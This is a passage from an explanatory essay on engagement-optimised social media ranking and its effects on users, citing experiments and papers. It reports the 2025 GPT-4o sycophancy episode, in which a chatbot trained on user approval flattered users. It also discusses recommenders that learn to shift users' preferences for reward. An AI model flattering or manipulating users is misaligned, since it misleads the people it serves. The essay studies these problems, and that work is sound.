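score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user will take action i, and wᵢ is the weight of that action. Social Media Today lists the main weights from August 2026. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 5 and copying the link for 20. Some weights were negative, such as −43 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

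The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes and reports a post already has. Many users divided 234 by 0.5 and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance that a viewer will report a post might be one in a thousand, which would hardly affect the score if the weight were small.

Suppose the driver follows three accounts, and each has just posted something. The percentages are invented and the weights are X's.

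| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Not interested (−43) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local politician calls bus drivers overpaid | 2% | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.78 |
| A union adviser explains a change to drivers' pensions | 20% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.41 |
| A dog takes the bus by itself | 40% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.23 |

The driver would call the pension advice the most worthwhile of the three, since it could save her money. The algorithm still ranks the politician first because she is likely to respond by criticising him.

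Small changes in the predictions can reverse this order. If the predicted chance that she taps "not interested" on the politician's post were 2 per cent instead of 1, the post would score 0.35 and fall below the pension advice. The penalty can therefore lower the ranking of infuriating posts, but only for people who tap "not interested" instead of arguing.

X also raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 when an original post comes from somebody who follows the user back. If the pension advice came from such a colleague, it would score 0.86 and come first. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke responses, and that boosting friends' posts had cut it by an order of magnitude. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his statement, which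 came without data. If he is right, changing a single number in a configuration file greatly reduced the ragebait in people's feeds.

### What X has disclosed

Twitter first published its code in March 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author responds to. An early analysis, NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, valued a reply at 27 reposts, about twice what those weights imply. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* mentions that Twitter soon edited the file, which may explain the difference.

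X released newer code in January 2026, but the computer scientist John Thickstun called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release added the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

The weights have kept changing. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the penalty for "not interested" rose from about 43 in August to 55.72 in a release after 24 November. By then X had also created a label for posts that fish for replies, which are meant to get no points for predicted replies. Without those points, the politician's post in the example would score −0.22 and come last. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active, because one switch is missing from the public code. An insult that draws replies without asking for them might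 also not get the label. Outsiders still can't confirm that the live service runs the code X publishes.

### How active users shape everyone's feed

A ranking that rewards active responses gives more influence to the people who respond most. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studied this by recruiting hundreds of people to use a small news site built for the study. Each person saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one and could then highlight it, which stood in for liking or sharing. A click added 1 point to the article's popularity and a highlight added a bonus of up to 100. At the highest setting, one reader who clicked and highlighted counted as much as 101 who only clicked.

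People with more extreme views highlighted more often. When the site gave a large bonus and ranked articles separately for left, centre and right, articles that appealed to extreme readers rose in the list and less extreme readers clicked on them more often. The experiment with human participants introduced the bonus and the separate rankings together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It also measured what people read, not whether their politics changed.

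### Engagement, choice, reflection and welfare

One evening the bus driver leaves her phone on the kitchen counter and glances at it while she washes up. It plays forty minutes of near-misses between buses and cyclists. These videos get more engagement than anything else the app could have shown her. If the app had offered her a menu, she would have chosen a comedy sketch at that moment.

When she plans her week on Sunday, she says she would like to spend her evenings on Spanish lessons. This is her reflective preference, meaning what a person wants after thinking it over, which may differ from what they do in the moment. The video that would do most for her welfare, or how well her life goes, is a short film about sleep apnoea. She doesn't know she has this breathing disorder, which makes her drowsy at the wheel.

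A feed that optimised for engagement would show her more near-misses. If the company asked her what she wanted, she would get the Spanish lessons but not the film, because she doesn't know she needs it. A company that tried to optimise welfare directly might show her the film, but it would have to decide what was good for millions of people. Most proposals for better feeds therefore aim at reflective preference, even though it is an imperfect guide to welfare.

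### Why more use can mean less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model each user as two selves. The reflective self compares the app with other ways to spend the time and decides whether to open it. The impulsive self considers only the next item and, if it is tempting enough, continues even when the reflective self would have stopped. The company can see how long the person stayed but not which self decided to stay.

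A simplified version with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose the app has ten minutes of worthwhile posts for the driver each evening. Each of those minutes is worth 3 units to her, and every minute on the app costs her 1 unit, which is what she would have gained from doing something else. After ten minutes she is 20 units better off. The posts are then worthless, but after each minute there is a probability p that her impulsive self continues for another. On average she stays p/(1 − p) extra minutes, so

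net value = 20 − p/(1 − p).

| Chance of continuing | Average minutes on the app | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 19 |
| 90% | 19 | 11 |
| 96% | 34 | −4 |

Her use triples while the app goes from helping her to harming her. A manager looking only at minutes would see steady improvement. In the last row, she would be better off never opening the app, and if she realised this, she might suddenly delete it after months of rising use. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such sudden exits are hard to explain with ordinary models.

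Longer use can also benefit the user. If the app had twenty minutes of worthwhile posts and a 50 per cent chance of continuing, she would stay for 21 minutes and gain 39 units. That is almost the same viewing time as in the table's middle row, but more than three times the value. Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness couldn't use viewing time to tell the two cases apart.

The model counts only the reflective self's gains and losses. Someone who thinks an hour of mindless scrolling is a good way to relax would estimate less harm. But that view is harder to defend for people who regret the hour afterwards, and harder still for those who use an app they wish did not exist.

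Autoplay and endless scrolling make people more likely to keep reading or watching by removing the effort of continuing, without making the next item any better. A web page used to end, and the reader had to click to see more. With endless scrolling, new posts load before she reaches the bottom, and with autoplay the next video starts unless she stops it.

*Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) argues that features such as autoplay exploit cognitive biases and keep people engaged far longer than they intended, but it doesn't measure the effect. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues measured it in an experiment with 76 Netflix users, who watched less each day when autoplay was off. This is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show whether people missed the episodes they didn't watch. Autoplay can also be convenient, for example when someone plays music while cooking.

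### An audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one to find out whether a real feed gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

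The chronological feed shows what people get from their own choice of whom to follow. Twitter's engagement feed was angrier, so the accounts people follow don't fully explain its anger. An earlier version of the paper reports that 62 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the opposing political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed.

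After reading tweets from the engagement feed, people also felt slightly worse about their political opponents. They reported more happiness, but more anger, sadness and anxiety too. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tests its software partly by checking whether people come back.

Tweets from political opponents made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological one. The engagement feed therefore didn't isolate people from the other side, but it did show them more hostility.

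Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Across all topics, they slightly preferred the engagement feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but on politics they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be rated higher than a random chronological tweet about 52 times in 100 overall and about 45 times in 100 on politics.

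These differences are too small to support the popular idea that feeds mostly show people things they hate. Twitter's own experiments found that people spend longer on the site with the engagement feed, yet they hardly like its tweets any better. This fits the two-selves model but doesn't prove it, because people might also stay longer because they value keeping up with an argument, which ratings of single tweets wouldn't measure.

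The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and X has changed its weights many times since. The chronological feed also reflects more than people's own choices, because over the years Twitter's software influenced whom they followed and writers learned what it rewarded. The audit may therefore understate the software's long-term effect on both feeds.

A later study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues suggests that replies are a large part of the explanation. They asked 715 American users of X about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in the users' feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values, but X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values. Users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8 per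 cent of interactions, but they often went to posts users disagreed with, and 404 Media reports that replies seemed to have an outsized influence on the ranking.

Epstein's study observed feeds without changing them, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but Bier's statement makes that explanation more likely. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior researcher, says platforms treat every kind of engagement "as a kind of desire for more of that kind of content".

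### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies train chatbots to raise a score, much as they do with the algorithms that sort feeds. People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely. If the ratings come from users in the middle of a conversation, the chatbot learns to give answers that please them at that moment.

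On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them absurdly. It praised bad business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job and sell an unpromising gadget. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 40 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer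 scores 0.6 and has an 80 per cent chance. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if the chance of a thumbs-up is added with a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.2.

The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured whether users liked the answers, which the new training signal also rewarded, so it could hardly have revealed that users sometimes like the wrong answers.

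GPT-4o is a single case, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Still, Sharma and colleagues found something similar in conversations with Claude, where users gave above-average ratings to exchanges that could distort their beliefs or choices. The GPT-4o case also shows that users can force a correction when the fault is obvious, though they might not have noticed if the flattery had grown a little with every update.

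### The defence of engagement

Engagement has advantages as a measure of value. Most users never answer a survey, and those who do may say they want documentaries that they would never watch. Platforms can collect clicks and viewing times from everyone at almost no cost, and these show what people spend their time on. Milli and colleagues don't want platforms to abandon engagement, and in the earlier version they expect it to remain an important part of any ranking.

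A person can also value replying to a political opponent. The bus driver may think it her duty to answer a politician who insults her colleagues, and a feed that hid his post to protect her mood would leave her less able to influence the debate. An angry reply gives the software very little evidence of whether she was glad to have seen the post.

The defence is more convincing for years of use than for single clicks. A misleading headline can attract a click, but people who feel cheated may not return. Facebook reported in 2022 that when it sent some users far fewer notifications, they visited less at first but more in the long run. If it had judged the change after two weeks, it would have rejected it. But in the two-selves model, people can keep returning to something they regret, so even years of use don't prove that it is valuable.

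### Surveys and other signals

Companies can use some users' survey answers to predict how others would answer. YouTube asks a small number of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, then trains a model on their ratings to estimate how everyone else would rate what they watch. A ranking formula can then use the predicted answers like any other prediction.

In the earlier example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the driver would call the politician's post worthwhile, a 60 per cent chance for the pension advice and a 30 per cent chance for the dog. If that answer had a weight of 1, the pension advice would score 1.01, the politician 0.83 and the dog 0.53. X already shows some users a survey in their feed, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A survey changes what people see only if the company gives the answers enough weight, and a company that sells advertising loses money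 if people spend less time on the app as a result.

Milli and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. They kept the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People who choose on reflection may therefore choose to hear less from those they disagree with.

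When a reader had rated several tweets equally, the researchers chose the ones without hostility instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It satisfied readers just as well, since it only broke ties. The researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from, so the test is weak evidence of what a platform could do with thousands. The effect may also depend on which groups are involved, because other researchers found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own race or religion.

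Users could also set the goals themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that lets people choose how much weight their feed gives to basic human values. Software then scores each post by the values it expresses. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that matched the values they had chosen and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. The experiments don't show whether many people would use such controls or be happier after a year. Epstein, whose team has built a similar browser extension, worries that people might end up seeing only posts that express their own values.

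All of these alternatives rely on people's wants being at least partly independent of the feed. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users suggests that the feed may partly shape their political opinions (Nature Asia, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes*, 2026). If months of angry posts changed what the driver said she wanted, a survey would record the change as her own preference, and the feed would then give her more of the same.

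## Whether recommender systems change what people want

A preference shift occurs when what a recommender system shows someone changes what they want. Suppose a bus driver has started watching videos of cycling accidents every evening. If weeks of these videos gave her an appetite for them that she wouldn't otherwise have developed, her preferences have shifted. But she may have liked such videos all along, in which case her feed is serving an existing taste. Or one of them may have taught her that a junction on her route is dangerous, and she watches the rest to learn how to avoid a crash. In that case the feed has informed her, but she still wants what she wanted before, which is to drive without hitting anyone.

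A person's viewing record can look much the same whether or not the feed has changed what they want, and people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep bringing the illness up. Following one group of users over time therefore can't show whether the feed changed their preferences, so researchers have to compare similar people who see different feeds.

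A site's audience can also change without any individual user changing. If a news site publishes more inflammatory stories, moderate readers may leave and readers with extreme views may join, which would make the average reader more extreme. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) counts this as a separate way for a recommender to improve its predictions, because its accuracy rises when the users who are hardest to predict leave.

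### Why predictable users get more clicks

Russell claims that predictable users would be worth more to a recommender, and a simple example shows why. Suppose an app shows two people one post each evening, about either sport or politics, and each person clicks only if the post matches what they want that evening. The first wants sport on a random half of evenings and politics on the rest, so she clicks about half the time whatever the app shows her. The second wants politics nine evenings out of ten, so he clicks on 90 per cent of evenings if the app always shows him politics. He is no keener on the app than she is. But if the app could make her wants as lopsided as his, it would get almost twice as many clicks from her.

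Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, and he names the resurgence of fascism as one consequence of the algorithms' influence. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage. The questioner accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change people's preferences, but doubts that this is already happening. The questioner expects today's systems to gain far more by matching posts to people's existing tastes, because changing people is hard and random variation in their behaviour could easily hide the benefit. A site can also make someone's clicks more predictable by introducing them to a channel they turn out to like, which informs them without changing their preferences.

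One reply to the question cites Facebook's experiments with using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, which can depend on later outcomes. Such a system could have an incentive to change its users, but the experiments aren't evidence that it changed anyone.

### A shift that pays off over ten sessions

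An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether later rewards count. If the app serves the driver's present taste, it gets 0.6 units of engagement from her per session. If it pushes another kind of content, it gets only 0.4 in each of the first two sessions, but her taste then changes and it gets 0.9 in every later session.

| Sessions | Serve the present taste | Push the other content |
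|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 to 10 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Total | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A one-step system, which counts only the next session, keeps serving her present taste because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. If the system counts all ten sessions, it pushes the other content instead. Four sessions are enough for this to produce a higher total than serving her present taste.

It can pay off even if it usually fails. Suppose her taste changes with probability q, and otherwise she goes back to giving 0.6 a session after the first two. The expected total from pushing is then

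0.8 + 8 × [0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)] = 5.6 + 2.4q,

which is more than 6.0 whenever q is above one in six. This weakens the objection that people are hard to change. The objection about random variation still stands, because the software would have to connect what it showed her in the first session with what she did in the tenth, after everything else that had happened to her in between.

Someone who finds jazz dull for two evenings and then loves it for years would produce the same engagement figures. The figures therefore can't be used to tell whether a person would welcome or resent a change in their tastes.

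A one-step recommender system, which optimises only for the user's immediate response to each post, can also change people, because a taste may grow simply from being served. But unlike a system that optimises for responses over time, it isn't rewarded for choosing a post for its later effect on the user.

### How training can bring the incentive back

An engineer who wants to avoid preference shifts might therefore reward a recommender only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found that this may not be enough. They call an incentive hidden if a system could score better by following it but behaves as though it weren't there. Changing how engineers train the system can make it start following the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

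Their clearest demonstration is a game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. A program that cooperates loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. Over many rounds, always cooperating earns half a point more per round than never cooperating, but a program rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate. With ordinary training, the programs almost never learned to cooperate.

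The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate entered each round with the point they had earned in the one before, so they scored higher and the procedure copied them. When the population was large, cooperation often took over. A simpler method without this copying also failed in three of five runs, apparently because it credited the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one.

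Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that showing people an article makes them more interested in similar ones, and that people who like the top article visit more often. These assumptions made some drift in interests inevitable, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and the simulated readers' interests changed faster and further. But the extra drift occurred only among recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. This partly supports the forum's sceptic, since weak systems may be unable to exploit the incentive, but it also suggests that better prediction could make the problem worse.

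The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by moving each copy to a different environment at every step, so that any benefit from changing an environment went to the next copy placed there. This mostly worked in the simple games but failed on the news site.

Platforms do something similar to population-based training when they run several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one that brings the most people back. Each version may rank posts by immediate reactions, but choosing between versions this way favours long-term effects on users, which could include changed preferences. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, and a company that compares a handful of versions selects much less strongly than a procedure that copies and discards programs thousands of times.

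### Estimating and penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies check a recommender for preference shifts before they release it:

1. The company trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, to estimate what they want and how that changes.
2. It uses the model to simulate how the same users would change under the new recommender.
3. It compares the result with a baseline that it considers safe.
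4. If the difference is large, it retrains the recommender with a penalty for moving users away from the baseline.

The hardest part is choosing the baseline. Carroll and colleagues use two. One is what users wanted at the start. The other is what they would come to want if the feed chose posts at random, which stands in for how people would change without a recommender. The training score for an item then has three parts:

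score = x · u(now) + x · u(start) + x · u(random),

where x describes the item a user chose, u describes a set of preferences, and x · u is how much someone with those preferences would engage with the item. If the driver enjoys accident videos only because the feed has changed her, they score well on the first part and badly on the others.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The figures are totals over a series of interactions.

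| Recommender | Engagement | Same items judged by starting preferences | Same items judged by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement than the one-step system, from items that would have had almost no value to users given their initial preferences. The one-step system shifted users in the same direction, but much less. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

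A real company couldn't observe its users' true preferences, so it would have to rely on the model's estimates. In the simulation, those estimates made the unpenalised long-horizon system look safer than it was, with a combined score of 8.91 when the true score was 6.33. Its estimated score was still lower than the penalised system's.

The results show only what could happen, because the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Both baselines are also poor standards for real life. Requiring a feed to keep people close to their starting preferences would penalise one that taught someone to love jazz, and nobody develops their preferences by choosing from a random selection of everything ever posted. Carroll and colleagues accept this and offer the baselines only to flag changes that deserve a closer look.

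### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on real users came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed for randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on each platform.

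The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw, and they spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut uncivil posts by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's political knowledge, how far apart they were on political issues, or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one.

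UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes two companion experiments, also three months long. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent of the news they saw, but their political opinions didn't measurably change. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with about 63,000 users, which removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and found no effect either.

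These results are strong evidence on a narrow question. The samples were large and the feeds changed a lot, so if three months of a different feed had a large effect on the average user's politics, the experiments would probably have detected it. The researchers suggested several reasons why they found no such effect. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of all the media they see. People rarely change their minds during a bitter election. The volunteers' friends also still had the usual algorithm, which affected what those friends saw and shared.

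Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, an academic whom the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda". Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its standard algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. For part of the experiment, the volunteers with the ordinary feed therefore saw less misinformation than usual.

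### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All of the Meta experiments took something away from people who had been using the algorithm for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, the researchers paid a random half of all participants to use the algorithmic feed and the other half to use the chronological feed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 American users completed the final survey.

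The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't see Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
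| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. On a single measure that combines the political questions, switching the algorithm on moved people by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Mainly Republicans and independents moved, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

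The difference between the columns is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison for switching off included about 3,760 people and the one for switching on only about 1,200, so an effect of the same size would have been easier to detect for switching off.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Some people who switched to it began following conservative activists. At the end of the study, about 24 per cent of the posts in those people's chronological feeds would have come from conservative accounts, compared with 15 per cent for people who had never switched.

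This would also explain why switching off the algorithm has no measured effect. Suppose the driver has used the algorithmic feed for five years and follows thirty accounts she discovered through it. If she now switches to a chronological feed, she still sees those accounts and keeps whatever opinions she has picked up from them. Comparing her with someone who stays on the algorithmic feed measures only the effect of the most recent weeks, because both have already used it for five years. If this explanation is right, the Meta results are compatible with a large effect before 2020, though they don't show that there was one.

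Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give the idea some support, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving it before the 2020 election seemed to lower support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

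A different explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. People have to go out of their way to choose a chronological feed, and those who do might react more strongly to losing it. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

The experiment also doesn't show whether people's preferences changed. Someone who reads many posts about crime may come to believe that it is rising and rank it higher as a political issue, without wanting safe streets any more than before. Similarly, someone may follow a new account because the algorithm helped them find a writer who suits tastes they already had. The study is good evidence that a feed can change political opinions within weeks, but some of that change probably came from new information, including misleading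 information, and nobody knows how much.

Evidence about everyday tastes is older and more limited. In experiments by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), people saw the rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give a television programme, then rated the programme themselves. Their ratings moved towards the false prediction. Their preferences might have shifted slightly, or the number might have swayed their answers without changing how much they enjoyed the programme.

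### Ranking feeds differently

If rankings can influence people, a different ranking could in principle reduce the harm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved posts with at least four signs down the feed for some participants and added more of these posts for others. The 1,256 participants who completed the study had their normal feeds for three days, then the altered ones for seven.

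Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer of the hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The estimates are imprecise: the first could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment, so those effects probably faded quickly.

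Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation on the same platform. The two results are compatible, because switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news and entertainment users see, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only users' exposure to the posts most likely to cause hostility.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly gave 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. The first alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up. The second did the same and also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about each party. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language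 model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added articles from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. On the study's main index of polarisation, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The added news and the ranking that moved insults down had the largest effects, at a little over 0.04 standard deviations each. Trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

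With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the feed added news or challenged stereotypes. A feed that makes people less hostile may therefore give them less of what they enjoy, and somebody has to decide which matters more. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the ethical problem. A ranking that can make millions of people a little warmer towards their opponents could also make them colder, or make them warmer towards a government.

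Letting users give the instructions avoids part of that problem. Trattner reports that in October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Meta combines these descriptions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what happens when the two conflict. If the driver asks for Spanish lessons but then watches an accident video to the end, a system that gives enough weight to her behaviour will soon show her accident videos again.

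Instructions share a weakness with survey answers, since the feed may already have changed the people who give them. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll in which 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent algorithmic ones. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may teach people to like them, and a single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

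### Years of exposure and whole populations

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, while many adults have used algorithmic feeds since they were teenagers. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the full effect on each person, because people in the industry find that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That may be true of habits such as how often someone opens an app, but tastes and values could change much more slowly. If someone's taste in music moves a fifth of the way each year towards what she hears, it would move only about 3 per cent of the way in seven weeks. Few experiments could detect that, but over a decade it would greatly change what she listened to.

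The experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people at a time, so they could not detect effects that reach everyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. If politicians post more insults as a result, their followers with chronological feeds will see more insults too, and an experiment that compares them with followers who have ranked feeds will miss the effect. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the Meta study. Stray and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to work better if a whole platform adopts them, because writers and politicians would then have a reason to post differently.

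Simulations can partly explore whether recommender systems change what people want. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Each user would retweet 1.5 fewer posts on average, but engagement rose in a third of the simulated outcomes. The simulation measures retweets and how users cluster into groups, so it doesn't show whether their wants would change. A platform could find out more by changing the ranking for everyone in some countries or language communities and comparing them with the rest over several years.

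### Whether the system aims at the shift

For Russell's claim to hold, recommenders must learn to change people because changed people click more. The shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured could have happened without such learning. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks it may be a by-product. On his account, the algorithm promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which at that time happened to be conservative, and people's opinions followed. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 did not reward changing what a user would want a month later. The shift could also have come from a preference among X's owners or engineers, or from a habit of keeping whichever version of the feed brought most people back.

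Researchers could test the claim directly by giving some users a recommender trained on the next click and others one trained on months of use. If the second recommender had learned to shift preferences, it would show some people content they engaged with less at first. Their choices would then change, and their engagement would rise above the other group's, as in the ten-session example. None of the field experiments looked for this pattern or measured whether users became easier to predict.

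Which remedy would work depends on what causes any shift in what people want. If recommenders shift people's preferences because long-horizon training rewards it, companies could shorten the horizon or add a penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues tested. If the shifts are by-products of showing people whatever gets a reaction, a one-step recommender will cause them too, and companies would have to change which reactions they optimise for.

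## How convenience and safety could make people matter less to one another

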